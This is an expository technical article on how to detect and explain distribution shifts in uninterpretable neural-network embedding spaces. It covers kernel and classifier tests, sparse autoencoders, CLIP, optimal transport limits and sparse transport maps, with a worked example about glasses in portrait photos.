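# Explaining distribution shifts in uninterpretable embedding spaces

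## What shifts in an embedding space, and what an explanation must say

A neural network works on numbers, so a part of it called the encoder first converts each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector is the input's embedding, and the embedding space is the set of all vectors the encoder could produce. Training tends to put similar inputs close together in that space, and search engines, spam filters and recommendation systems rely on this. But training does not give each number a meaning. Coordinate 412 of a photograph's embedding, for example, usually does not correspond to brightness, the age of the person pictured, or any other property that has a name.

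The data that reaches a model changes over time. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of phishing emails that no longer resemble the ones a filter learned from, and a new topic appearing in customer chats. Such a change is called distribution shift, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives later. The standard types are covariate shift (the mix of inputs changes), label shift (the mix of correct answers changes) and concept shift (the same input now calls for a different answer).

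Statistical tests for detecting distribution shifts are old and fairly good. Explaining what changed is a newer problem, which *ShapShift* (2026) describes as historically under-explored but gaining traction. From here on, "shift explanation" means a description, short enough for a person to use, of how one set of vectors differs from another.

### Changed data, changed encoder

An encoder f maps an input x to an embedding z = f(x). The source is the set of embeddings from before the change, and the target is the set from after it. The distribution of z can shift because the distribution of x changed while f stayed the same, which is called a data shift. It can also shift because someone retrained or fine-tuned f and then ran the same inputs through it, which is an encoder change. The usual categories of covariate, label and concept shift don't cover encoder changes, since they describe inputs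 and labels but leave out the encoder.

After a data shift, an investigator has two sets of vectors and no natural way to pair a vector in one set with a vector in the other. After an encoder change, every input has both an old and a new embedding, and subtracting them makes sense if the new encoder uses its coordinates in roughly the same way as the old one. This is often true after fine-tuning, which starts from the old encoder, but may not be after retraining from scratch.

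Both can happen at once, for instance when a company updates its model in the same month that its customers change. If the old inputs are still on file, the change in the mean embedding splits into two parts. Let P and Q be the old and new input distributions, f and g the old and new encoders, and E the average:

E_Q[g(x)] − E_P[f(x)] = (E_Q[g(x)] − E_P[g(x)]) + (E_P[g(x)] − E_P[f(x)])

The first bracket is the data shift measured through the new encoder, and the second is the encoder change measured on the old data. One could also measure the data shift through the old encoder, but the two parts would then generally have different values, because the encoders may respond differently to whatever is new in the data. This alternative requires running the old encoder on the new data, but it needs only the stored embeddings of the old inputs, not the inputs themselves. An investigator who has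 kept neither the old inputs nor the old encoder cannot separate the two changes.

### How a test detects a shift

The simplest check is to average the source and target vectors separately and measure the distance between the two means. This takes little compute, but it misses any change that leaves the mean the same, such as a change in spread or shape.

The standard remedy is a kernel two-sample test, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, set out in full. A kernel k is a function that scores how similar two vectors are, typically close to 1 for near neighbours and falling towards 0 with distance. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, compares similarity within each set to similarity across them:

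MMD² = average k(source, source) + average k(target, target) − 2 × average k(source, target)

If both sets come from one distribution, a vector is on average as similar to members of the other set as to members of its own, so the sum is near zero. To judge whether a value is large, the analyst pools the vectors, splits them at random into two new sets, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the quantity that the statistic estimates is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution of equal mean and variance. The kernel method detects the Laplace distribution's sharper peak and heavier tails, which a comparison of means would miss.

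A third approach is to train a classifier to tell source from target, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. Their method labels the source vectors 0 and the target vectors 1, shuffles them together, trains the classifier on some of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing changed, accuracy stays near 50%. With 1,000 vectors held back, the standard deviation from chance alone is about 1.6 percentage points, so 53% is already suspicious. Lopez-Paz and Oquab count it as an advantage that people understand accuracy, whereas kernel tests return values in units that are hard to interpret.

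Another option is to test each coordinate separately and correct for the number of tests. When the coordinates are quantities like price or age, this method is the easiest to interpret, but it cannot detect a change in how coordinates vary together, as Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. They compared several tests by adding changes of known size to a 137.5-million-row table from the online retailer Trendyol, whose columns were ordinary business features, not embeddings. For the stronger changes, a fast version of the kernel test caught 80.4% of the shifted portions with 3.2% false alarms. For the weak changes, which affected 0.57% of the data or less, it did not reliably distinguish shifted portions from unshifted ones. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that nothing changed, at least when the change affects few items.

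All of this depends on which vectors are tested. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different results in different latent spaces. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) describe the extreme case, where many inputs map to the same vector and the inputs can shift without changing the vectors' distribution. They thought this unlikely unless an adversary arranges it. But if an encoder records nothing about glasses, its embeddings will not shift when glasses become common, and no explanation built on those embeddings can identify the change.

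### Why a positive test is not a description

A positive test result can provide very little information about a shift. *CondRelBench* (2026), a benchmark with text from PubMed, Reddit and a synthetic source, includes kernel tests on the embeddings of each pair of sources. All three pairs differed significantly, with the same corrected p-value of 0.002997. This is 3/1001, the smallest value that a test with 1,000 shuffles can return after correction for three comparisons, so most likely every test returned its minimum. If so, we cannot use the p-values to rank the pairs by how far apart they are, or to tell whether the difference lies in vocabulary, tone or subject.

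For example, suppose 10% of people in a collection of portrait photos wear glasses, and 30% do in a later collection, with nothing else changed. Suppose also that the encoder produces 768 coordinates, and that wearing glasses adds one unit along a fixed direction v. The mean embedding then moves by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 along v. If v is spread evenly over the coordinates, each of its entries has size 1/√768, or about 0.036, so each coordinate of the mean moves by 0.2 × 0.036, or about 0.007.

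Now suppose everything else in the photos makes each coordinate vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that each collection has 1,000 photos. Along v, the shift is about 11 times its standard error, so it is easy to detect if we know to look in that direction. In a single coordinate it is only 1.6 times the standard error, which is unremarkable. Testing every coordinate with a strict correction for multiple comparisons would still detect a shift, because about six of the 768 coordinates would pass the threshold by chance. Fresh samples of photos would produce about six different ones. Both tests would be right that the collections differ, but their lists of "shifted coordinates" would be useless for explaining how.

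A classifier does somewhat better on the same data. If glasses are the only difference, the best it can do is guess "target" for everyone who wears them and "source" for everyone else, which is right 60% of the time. On 1,000 held-out photos, 60% accuracy is overwhelming evidence of a shift, but it doesn't show what changed, since an equal change in how many people wear hats would give the same result.

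Real shifts need not be so evenly spread. *NEO* (2025) found that in embeddings of corrupted images, the coordinate that changed most was one of fewer than 50 for 80% of the data. This makes a shift easier to detect but not much easier to describe, because those coordinates still have no known meaning. For large text embeddings, Gupta and colleagues found that a fairly small random subset of coordinates measured drift about as well as a larger one, as one would expect if the information is spread redundantly across many coordinates.

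### When people can read the samples, and when they cannot

After a test detects a shift, an investigator may be able to go back to the inputs, such as the photos in the glasses example. In *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, Kulinski and Inouye (2023) distinguish two kinds of unreadable data by whether this is possible. To explain a shift, they look for simple transport maps, which are functions that move source points so that they are distributed like the target.

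People can interpret a photograph even though they can't interpret a single pixel value or embedding coordinate. Kulinski and Inouye use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, as their example, and suggest showing people a photo next to a version altered to look as if it came from the other collection.

In the raw output of a materials-science simulation, the numbers have no everyday meaning, and a person learns nothing from looking at the whole sample either. Someone must first find a set of meaningful features, which Kulinski and Inouye called "still an open problem". If that step fails, a map between the two sets of vectors is meaningless too, however well it fits.

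An earlier workshop paper, *Towards Explaining Image-Based Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye), warned that comparing a grid of source images with a grid of target images can be uninterpretable or even misleading. The glasses example shows how. In grids of 20 photos each, one expects two people with glasses in the source grid and six in the target grid, a gap of four. But if half the people in both collections have some other trait, such as smiling, chance alone will produce a gap of four or more in that trait about 27% of the time. With a few dozen traits to notice, an observer will nearly always find several gaps as large as the real one, and each would make a plausible explanation.

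The source-versus-target classifier offers a better way to choose the photos. Rabanser and colleagues ranked new samples by how confidently the classifier assigned them to the target, then showed people the highest-ranked ones. For the glasses shift, most of those photos should show glasses. This narrows the search a good deal, but a person still has to work out what the selected photos have in common and may well get it wrong.

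### What a good explanation needs

Drawing on the wider literature on explaining models, Kulinski and Inouye say that an explanation should be contrastive and succinct, highlight what is abnormal, and have high fidelity. They say the right explanation depends heavily on the data, the task and what the operator already knows, and they offer no automatic way to measure whether a person will understand an explanation. For embeddings, the useful criteria are fidelity, brevity, wording a person can understand, and relevance to what the model does.

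Fidelity is how much of the measured shift the explanation accounts for. In the glasses example, "20 percentage points more people wear glasses" accounts for all of it. In real cases, the explanation leaves out part of the shift. Kulinski and Inouye point out that if an explanation covers 85% of a shift, we know how much is missing but not what information the missing 15% contains.

Brevity conflicts with fidelity. The full list of 768 mean differences reproduces the change in the mean exactly, but nobody can use it. Shortening the list risks losing part of the shift, so a fidelity score means little unless we know roughly how long the explanation was allowed to be.

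Most of the difficulty comes from requiring an explanation in ordinary words, because the words can be wrong even when the direction is right. If the real difference is that more people wear glasses, a method may find the direction v correctly but label it "older people", since older people wear glasses more often. Every number about the direction would still be right. Checking the label therefore takes different evidence from checking the vector. Ideally, the experimenters plant a difference in the data themselves, so that they know the right answer.

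Relevance depends on what the explanation is for. Kulinski and Inouye list scientific discovery, working out why a model failed, and distinguishing harmless changes from adversarial ones, and they concede that it is hard to define whether an explanation is actionable. When the purpose is to understand a model's behaviour, relevance can be at least partly made precise. If the model's output is a weighted sum of the coordinates, w·z + b, a shift Δ in the mean embedding changes the average output by exactly w·Δ. A shift along the glasses direction, however large, leaves the average output unchanged if that direction is perpendicular to w. The reverse case is more worrying, because an explanation can cover 95% of a shift while the model's output depends entirely on the other 5%.

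Rabanser and colleagues proposed a practical way to tell harmful shifts from benign ones. They obtain correct labels for the new samples that the source-versus-target classifier is most confident about, then measure how often the model gets them wrong. This check does not describe what changed in the data.

### Sparse autoencoders

Two tools for attaching words to vectors come up repeatedly in later work. One is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually train SAEs on activations, the vectors inside a network at a given layer, which are embeddings in a broad sense. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the two formulas, here with z for the vector:

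a = σ(W_enc z + b_enc)

ẑ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line encodes z by multiplying it by a matrix, adding an offset and applying a simple nonlinear function σ, which gives a much longer vector a. The second line computes the reconstruction ẑ, a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec, with the entries of a as weights. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to bring ẑ close to z, while penalising the SAE for using many nonzero entries in a. Each entry of a is a latent, one item of the dictionary. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 latents. Because only a few can be active at once, each tends to come to represent something that recurs in the data, often something a person can recognise.

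In the glasses example, the hope is that one column of W_dec points along v. Its latent would then be active on 10% of the source photos and 30% of the target photos, so a change too small to see in any of the 768 coordinates would appear as a threefold increase in how often one latent is active.

To label a latent, Jiang and colleagues gave a language model 10 random phrases that activate it and 10 that do not, and asked for a label for what the activating phrases share. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025), which trained an SAE on the embeddings of a search system, used the passages that activate each latent most strongly. Both procedures infer labels from a few examples, so a label is a hypothesis and can be too broad, too narrow or wrong. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* also found that latents active on very many passages tend to be abstract and harder to interpret.

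Differences in attributes outside the dictionary may also go undetected, as Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) warn in *LatentDiff*, which applies SAEs to image collections. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes another problem. When inputs shift, the network's activations can start to use directions that the SAE never learned to reconstruct, and explanations based on the SAE generally become less faithful. An SAE trained only on source data may therefore be least reliable on the part of the target data that is new.

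### CLIP's shared space for images and text

The other tool is CLIP, an OpenAI model described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. In the ViT-L/14 version, these vectors have 768 coordinates, as in the glasses example. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, for the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. The batches were very large, at 32,768 pairs.

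A phrase can therefore be compared directly with an image. To classify an image, one embeds it along with a set of candidate captions, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the caption with the highest similarity. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, this reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million training examples. Putting "A photo of a" before the category name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the name alone, partly because a single word can be ambiguous. For example, "boxer" is a dog breed in one dataset but could also mean an athlete.

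An investigator can apply the same method to a shift by finding which phrases are more similar to the target photos than to the source photos. The similarity of "a photo of a person wearing glasses" should increase. But the method only ranks the phrases it is given, so one will come first even if none is right. It also needs embeddings from CLIP or a similar model, because an unrelated image encoder has no matching text encoder. Radford and colleagues found CLIP quite poor at counting objects, judging the distance to the nearest car and classifying satellite images, so the method might well give the wrong caption for a shift from two people per photo to three.

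## What theory says two sets of vectors can reveal

With unlimited samples from both the source and the target, an investigator would know exactly how common each region of the embedding space was before and after the change. They still would not know which source point became which target point, or whether any point moved at all, because many accounts of the change would fit the samples equally well.

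Kulinski and Inouye prove this with a simple case. Let the source and target be Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂, both with identity covariance, so that each is a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. Then the map

T(x) = m₂ + R(x − m₁)

carries the source exactly onto the target for every rotation R, because a round cloud has the same shape after turning. In a space with 768 coordinates it takes 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 numbers to specify a rotation, and the two distributions determine none of them. If R is the identity, every point moves by m₂ − m₁. Under a half turn in the plane, a point at the left edge of the source lands at the right edge of the target. As explanations these have little in common, but no test on the two samples could choose between them.

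The same problem arises beyond Gaussians. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, discuss maps that rearrange the points of a distribution but leave the distribution unchanged. In one dimension, for example, x → −x + 2μ reflects a Gaussian about its mean μ. Combining a correct transport map with such a rearrangement gives a wrong map that fits just as well. Earlier work that they cite shows that these rearrangements exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions. In their tests, methods had to rotate pictures of handwritten digits by 90 degrees without matched examples to learn from. Several methods that only match distributions produced proper rotated digits, but often the wrong ones.

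### More glasses, or a change in every photo

In the glasses example, the share of people wearing glasses rises from 10% to 30%, which moves the mean by 0.2 along v. Moving every photo by 0.2 along v would change the mean by the same amount, but we can rule that out from the full distribution. The photos still form two clumps along v, at 0 and 1, whereas a uniform move would put the clumps at 0.2 and 1.2.

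But suppose glasses added only 0.1 units, equal to the standard deviation of everything else along v. The clumps would merge. With 1,000 photos in each collection, the change in the mean would still be about 4 times its standard error, so the investigator would be sure that a shift had occurred. However, they could not tell whether more people wore glasses or every photo had changed slightly, because the extra spread that distinguishes the two would be only about 1.6 times its standard error.

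Even when the clumps are well separated, two explanations fit the shift exactly. One is that the second collection includes a larger share of people who wear glasses. Weighting each glasses wearer in the source by 3 and everyone else by 7/9 reproduces the target without moving any vector. The other is that the same people came back and a fifth of them had put glasses on, which moves a fifth of the vectors by one unit.

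*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach, reweighting. It finds the weights that change the source least while matching chosen statistics of the target. But if nobody in the source wore glasses, no weights could produce a target in which 30% of people do.

### Optimal transport picks one map by assumption

The usual way to choose among maps is to take the one that moves points least. Let P be the source distribution and Q the target. The optimal transport map is the function T that minimises

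E_P ‖T(x) − x‖²

among all functions that carry P onto Q. A coupling is a looser arrangement, a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x follows P and y follows Q, so that one source point can go partly to several targets. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest coupling:

W₂²(P, Q) = min E ‖x − y‖²

For two samples of equal size, this means pairing each source vector with one target vector to minimize the total squared distance.

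Balakrishnan (2026), in *The Fundamental Limits of Valid Transport Map Estimation*, cites a theorem by Brenier that explains what the rule does. Under suitable conditions, every valid map is the optimal map combined with a rearrangement of the source, and optimal transport drops the rearrangement. For the two round Gaussians in d dimensions, the average cost of the map with rotation R is

‖m₂ − m₁‖² + 2(d − tr R)

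where tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. This is smallest when R is the identity. In the plane, a quarter turn adds 4 to the cost.

*Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) adopts the least-movement rule because it guarantees that a solution exists and is unique. That solution can still be wrong, since the samples contain no evidence that the true change followed the rule. In the digit task, the true change rotates every image by 90 degrees, which alters many pixels. The least-movement map might well pair a digit with a different digit that overlaps it.

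The answer also depends on how we measure distance. Suppose the source points are (0, 0) and (3, 2), and the target points are (3, 0) and (0, 2). Pairing them vertically gives a total squared distance of 4 + 4 = 8, and pairing them horizontally gives 9 + 9 = 18, so the points appear to have moved along the second coordinate. If we double the second coordinate of every point, the vertical total rises to 32 while the horizontal total stays at 18, so the points appear to have moved along the first coordinate instead.

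Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, treat this dependence as useful because it lets users control how they view the data. For example, raising the distances to a higher power makes the result more sensitive to outliers. This seems reasonable when the coordinates are physical quantities and the user has a reason for the choice. With embeddings, users often have no such reason, and the interpretable transport methods in the next section have the same problem.

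### The direction that separates is not always the direction of movement

A classifier can be trained to tell source from target without determining which source point moved to which target point. Its weights can badly misrepresent the shift when coordinates are correlated.

Take two coordinates, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 in both collections. Let the mean of the first rise by 1 while the mean of the second stays put. If the data are Gaussian, the best linear classifier has weights

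w = Σ⁻¹Δ = (1/0.19) × (1, −0.9) ≈ (5.3, −4.7)

where Σ is the covariance matrix and Δ = (1, 0) is the shift in the mean. The second weight is nearly as large as the first, although the second coordinate did not shift at all. Someone reading the weights would probably conclude that it had fallen.

The classifier uses the second coordinate to cancel noise. Most of the variation in the first coordinate also appears in the second, and subtracting 0.9 times the second leaves a variance of only 0.19. Accuracy rises from 69% with the first coordinate alone to 87% with both.

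In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) call such a coordinate a suppressor variable. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading, and the weight it gives to age looks like evidence that age is related to the disease. They list SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients among the popular attribution methods that give importance to suppressors, so replacing the raw weights with scores from these methods does not solve the problem.

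A simple remedy for linear classifiers is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) credits this remedy to earlier work by Haufe. In the example, Σw = (1, 0), so the suppressor drops out. Subtracting one set's mean from the other's would have given the same answer in this case.

The calculation also supports the practice, described earlier, of showing people the photos that the classifier assigns most confidently to the target. Suppose the second coordinate measures lighting. Within each collection, the covariance between the classifier's score and the coordinates is Σw, whose second entry is zero, so the score is uncorrelated with lighting. The top-ranked photos would therefore have ordinary lighting, even though lighting has a large weight.

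### Why the axes have no fixed meaning

Another hope is to find underlying factors in the space, such as lighting, age and pose, and describe the shift one factor at a time. The standard theory for this is independent component analysis (ICA). Its linear version assumes that each observed vector is x = Az + μ, where the entries of z are independent and the matrix A is unknown. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) explains that the data determine non-Gaussian factors up to their order, scale and sign. But Gaussian factors of equal variance can be rotated into one another without changing the data's distribution, for the same reason as with the round clouds.

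If x = f(z) for an arbitrary smooth invertible function f, knowing that the factors are independent is not enough to recover them, even if they are non-Gaussian. Forré describes a 1999 proof by Hyvärinen and Pajunen. With two coordinates, they replace the first with its percentile among all photos, and the second with its percentile among photos with the same first coordinate. The two percentiles are independent whatever the data. Starting from the second coordinate generally gives a different independent pair, and there are infinitely many others, so independence alone can't identify which pair represents lighting and age.

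Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for generative models in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that two models can produce identical data even when each model's factors are mixtures of the other's, so a method that separates the factors of one must mix up the factors of the other. The theorem covers arbitrary models, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit. Sparse autoencoders try to exploit such structure by assuming that only a few latents are active at once, although two training runs don't always yield the same dictionary.

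Retraining an encoder can change the axes of its embedding space. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) explains that if the next layer computes Az + b, replacing z with Qz and A with AQ⁻¹ changes nothing downstream, for any invertible matrix Q. Training therefore does little to favor one set of axes. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that such a change alters cosine similarities between embeddings while preserving their information, and *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same objection to using ordinary angles in language models. The scores of the best linear source-versus-target classifier stay the same because its weights compensate exactly for Q.

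Separately trained encoders can produce embeddings that match closely after a linear map. Roeder and colleagues showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that, within a large family of models, any two with the same outputs have embeddings that differ only by a linear map. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) compared pairs of models trained separately on the same data. GPT-type language models matched well up to a linear map, and masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, matched up to a rigid one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested whether steering vectors, which people add to a model's activations to change its output, could be transferred from one model to another. Across language and image models, a rotation achieved 81–92% of the effect of the best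 linear map.

These results hold only approximately. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models with nearly identical outputs can have very dissimilar embeddings.

One can study an encoder change by fitting a map from old embeddings to new ones and examining the differences that remain, as researchers do with word embeddings from different periods. A more flexible map will hide more of the real change. If retraining doubled the length of the glasses direction, a rotation could not account for the difference, but a general linear map would account for all of it. With 768 photos or fewer, some linear map will generally fit every pair of old and new embeddings exactly, so the quality of the fit is informative only when measured on photos that were not used to fit the map.

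### How many samples a map needs

So far the distributions have been known exactly. With finite samples, even the optimal transport map is very hard to estimate in high dimensions.

If two samples of 1,000 photos come from the same collection, with the glasses example's 768 coordinates but no glasses, a typical vector in the first sample is about 3.6 units from the nearest vector in the second. The gap is this large because the vectors can differ in so many coordinates. A transport calculation would therefore find that every photo had moved by about 3.6 units or more, even though nothing had changed. The true glasses shift has a Wasserstein distance of at most √0.2, or about 0.45. Hütter and Rigollet's *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps* (2019) warns that the distance between samples can be a poor proxy for the distance between distributions, as it is here.

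The average displacement is much more reliable than the individual pairs. Every way of pairing the vectors gives the same average, which is the difference between the two sample means. In the glasses example, this difference is about 11 times its standard error along v. A transport map can therefore have the right overall direction even when its individual "before and after" pairs are mostly noise.

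Perhaps one could do better by settling for any valid map instead of the optimal one, as many image generators do. Balakrishnan shows that this does not escape the problem. Any good map would also give a good estimate of the target distribution, and that is already hard. In two or more dimensions d, when the target has a density of smoothness s, the worst-case squared error of any method shrinks no faster than

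n^(−2(1+s)/(d+2s))

where n is the number of samples. For s = 1, halving this bound takes twice as many samples in 2 dimensions, 8 times as many in 10 dimensions, and about 10⁵⁸ times as many in 768. Real embeddings probably don't fill all 768 dimensions, so the practical outlook is likely better than the last figure. But how much better depends on the data, and an investigator would have to check.

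If small changes in the target cause only small changes in the optimal map, finding the optimal map is as hard as finding a valid map, up to a constant factor. Otherwise, it can be much harder. In one of Balakrishnan's examples, the source is a disk and the target is the same disk cut in half, with the halves pulled apart. Turning the line of the cut slightly barely changes the target, but the optimal map now sends a thin wedge of points to the opposite half. With n samples, the squared error in the optimal map is at least of order 1/n, while some valid map has an error of at most order 1/n².

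That is a good reason to use the easier map for generating images, but it helps less with explanation, because an explanation makes a claim about which points went where. If the optimal map is unstable, a fresh sample could noticeably change the explanation for points near the cut.

### When only a few variables shift

A shift is much easier to explain if it involves only a few meaningful variables. Amoukou and colleagues assume that the distribution of a small set of variables S changed, while the distribution of the other variables given S stayed the same. For each candidate set, they reweight the source data so that those variables match the target, then check whether the full distributions match. If a unique smallest set generated the shift, it is the smallest set that gives a perfect match.

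This can separate "more people wear glasses" from "the people are older". Suppose half the people in the source are over 50, and 16% of them wear glasses, compared with 4% of the younger half. Reweighting the source to raise the share of people with glasses from 10% to 30% also raises the share of over-50s to about 57%. If only glasses drove the shift, the target will have both of these shares. Reweighting by age to reach 57% would raise the share of people with glasses to only 10.8%, so a change in age alone can't explain the shift.

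With real samples no match is perfect, so the method chooses the smallest set whose estimated mismatch is within 5% of the best. Amoukou and colleagues restrict it to meaningful features, such as the columns of a table. The restriction makes sense because if the glasses direction is spread over all 768 coordinates, no small set of them accounts for the shift. The shift would be sparse if glasses had their own axis, but finding that axis is the original problem.

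Chen, Bello and colleagues (2024) show in *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* that one can sometimes skip that step. They assume that hidden variables influence one another linearly and that the same unknown matrix turns them into the observed data in every collection. Their method needs only two collections. It runs ICA on each collection, puts the recovered noise terms in a consistent order, and compares the corresponding rows of the estimated matrices. If a row differs by more than its sign, the causes of the corresponding hidden variable, or its amount of noise, changed.

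The result is surprisingly strong, but it only identifies which variables shifted, and someone still has to work out what those variables represent. It also requires each noise term to keep the same distribution after standardising. A yes-or-no trait with no causes in the model violates this requirement if its frequency goes from 10% to 30%, so the theorem would not cover the simplest form of the glasses shift.

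### What labels, pairs and text can add

If someone has marked every photo for glasses, counting the labels gives the change from 10% to 30%. Labels for something else can still narrow down the possible maps. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) builds on a proof that a map becomes identifiable when it must match several sufficiently different subgroups at once, such as the 2s with the 2s and the 9s with the 9s.

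Labels such as time periods or experimental conditions can also make nonlinear ICA identifiable if the factors vary enough between them. A before-and-after label has only two values, which is generally too few. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the main results of this type hold as the sample size tends to infinity and do not establish how much data is enough. Even with enough data, a factor's sign can remain unknown. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) identifies factors from how their scale varies between domains, but each factor's sign may flip from one domain to the next.

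Matched pairs give direct evidence of which point went where. Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single pair is enough if each input coordinate affects only a few output coordinates in a suitable pattern. On the digit task, the translation error was 0.20 with one pair, compared with 0.35 for a method that used a label for every digit and 0.60 to 0.81 for methods that only matched distributions. Turning outlines into rotated pictures of shoes was harder and took 10 pairs.

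The result depends mostly on the sparsity assumption, which leaves only a limited number of candidate maps to distinguish using the pair. A general rotation of an embedding space violates this assumption because every new coordinate depends on every old one. Even without noise, determining such a rotation in 768 dimensions would take 767 pairs in general position. This is much less of a problem when the encoder changes, because every input then supplies a pair.

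Pairs can also show whether the same people put on glasses or the second set contains different people. Labels for glasses can't distinguish these cases because the number of people wearing glasses rises in both, though a record of how the photos were collected might.

Text can name a shift and reduce the number of samples needed to detect it. With an encoder like CLIP, each phrase gives a direction, so 50 phrases replace one comparison in 768 dimensions with 50 comparisons in one dimension, for which 1,000 photos are usually plenty. But the list may not include a phrase that describes the change. Other phrases, such as "an elderly person", may well score higher on the target photos too, so the scores alone don't establish which phrase is the right explanation.

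## Transport maps and distance attribution, tested against known movements

Since many maps can carry the source onto the target, Kulinski and Inouye consider only maps that a person could read. The user chooses a set of simple maps, and the method looks for the map T in that set that minimises

E_P ‖T(x) − x‖² + λ W₂²(T(P), Q)

The first term is the average squared movement, as in ordinary optimal transport. The second is the squared Wasserstein distance between the moved source T(P) and the target Q, weighted by λ. Ordinary optimal transport requires T(P) to match Q exactly. A simple map usually can't do this, so this version penalises the mismatch instead.

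Recomputing the Wasserstein distance for every candidate map would be slow, so Kulinski and Inouye compute the ordinary optimal transport map once, then measure how far each T(x) lies from where that map sends x. They prove that the average of these squared gaps is at least as large as the second term, so making the average small also makes the mismatch small. But the simple map inherits any errors in the optimal one, which is hard to estimate accurately from samples in high dimensions.

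### Short maps depend on the axes

A k-sparse map moves points along at most k coordinates. Kulinski and Inouye pick the k coordinates whose means differ most between source and target. They then either add the mean difference to every point or let each point move by its own amount, copied from the optimal transport map. They score the result with a measure of fidelity called PercentExplained:

PercentExplained = 1 − W₂²(T(P), Q) / W₂²(P, Q)

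The score is 100% for a perfect match, 0% if every point stays in place, and negative if the map moves the source further from the target.

Suppose the source and target are Gaussians with the same covariance, and the mean shifts by (2, 1). The squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Moving only the first coordinate leaves a squared distance of 1, so that move explains 80% of the shift. Rotating the axes until the shift is equal on both coordinates, about 1.58 each, doesn't change the data, but moving one coordinate then leaves 2.5 and explains only 50%. The number of coordinates needed to explain a given share of the shift therefore depends on the axes, and an embedding space has no natural axes.

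In the glasses example, the shift is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, and a map that moves ten of them explains only about 0.4% of the shift. Moving all 768 by the mean difference explains about 30%, because it moves every photo even though only the share of people with glasses has changed.

*ShapShift* is better suited to changes in proportions. It attributes a change in a model's average prediction to changes in how common certain subgroups are, and reports the percentage left unexplained. In one test on tumour data, the average predicted rate of malignancy fell by 25.3 percentage points. The best of 100 decision trees left 0.4% of that fall unexplained, and the worst left 31.2%. But the subgroups come from named columns, so the method can't describe an embedding shift in words either.

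Kulinski and Inouye tested k-sparse maps on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, using about 30,000 coordinates, one for each word. For the shift from comments about women to comments about men, adding the mean difference for "man" explained 2.4% of the shift, and changing ten words explained 2.8%. Letting the size of the change vary between comments raised these figures to 6.9% and 16.8%. For the shift from non-toxic to toxic comments about women, ten words explained 0.3% with fixed changes and 10.5% with varying ones.

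The higher scores come with added complexity that k does not measure, because the full map now contains a separate adjustment for every comment. Kulinski and Inouye infer from the word lists that toxic comments tend to target individuals, since singular words such as "man" increase while plurals such as "women" decrease. This may well be right, but it rests on a few words from lists that leave almost 90% or more of the shift unexplained.

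### Moving clusters

If different groups shift in different ways, one short list of coordinates will fit badly. A k-cluster map instead divides the source into k clusters and moves each by its own vector. To form the clusters, Kulinski and Inouye join each source vector to its partner under optimal transport and run a standard clustering algorithm on the joined vectors. Clustering the source and target separately could give clusters that don't correspond, for instance if the source has a large cluster and a small one while the target has two of equal size.

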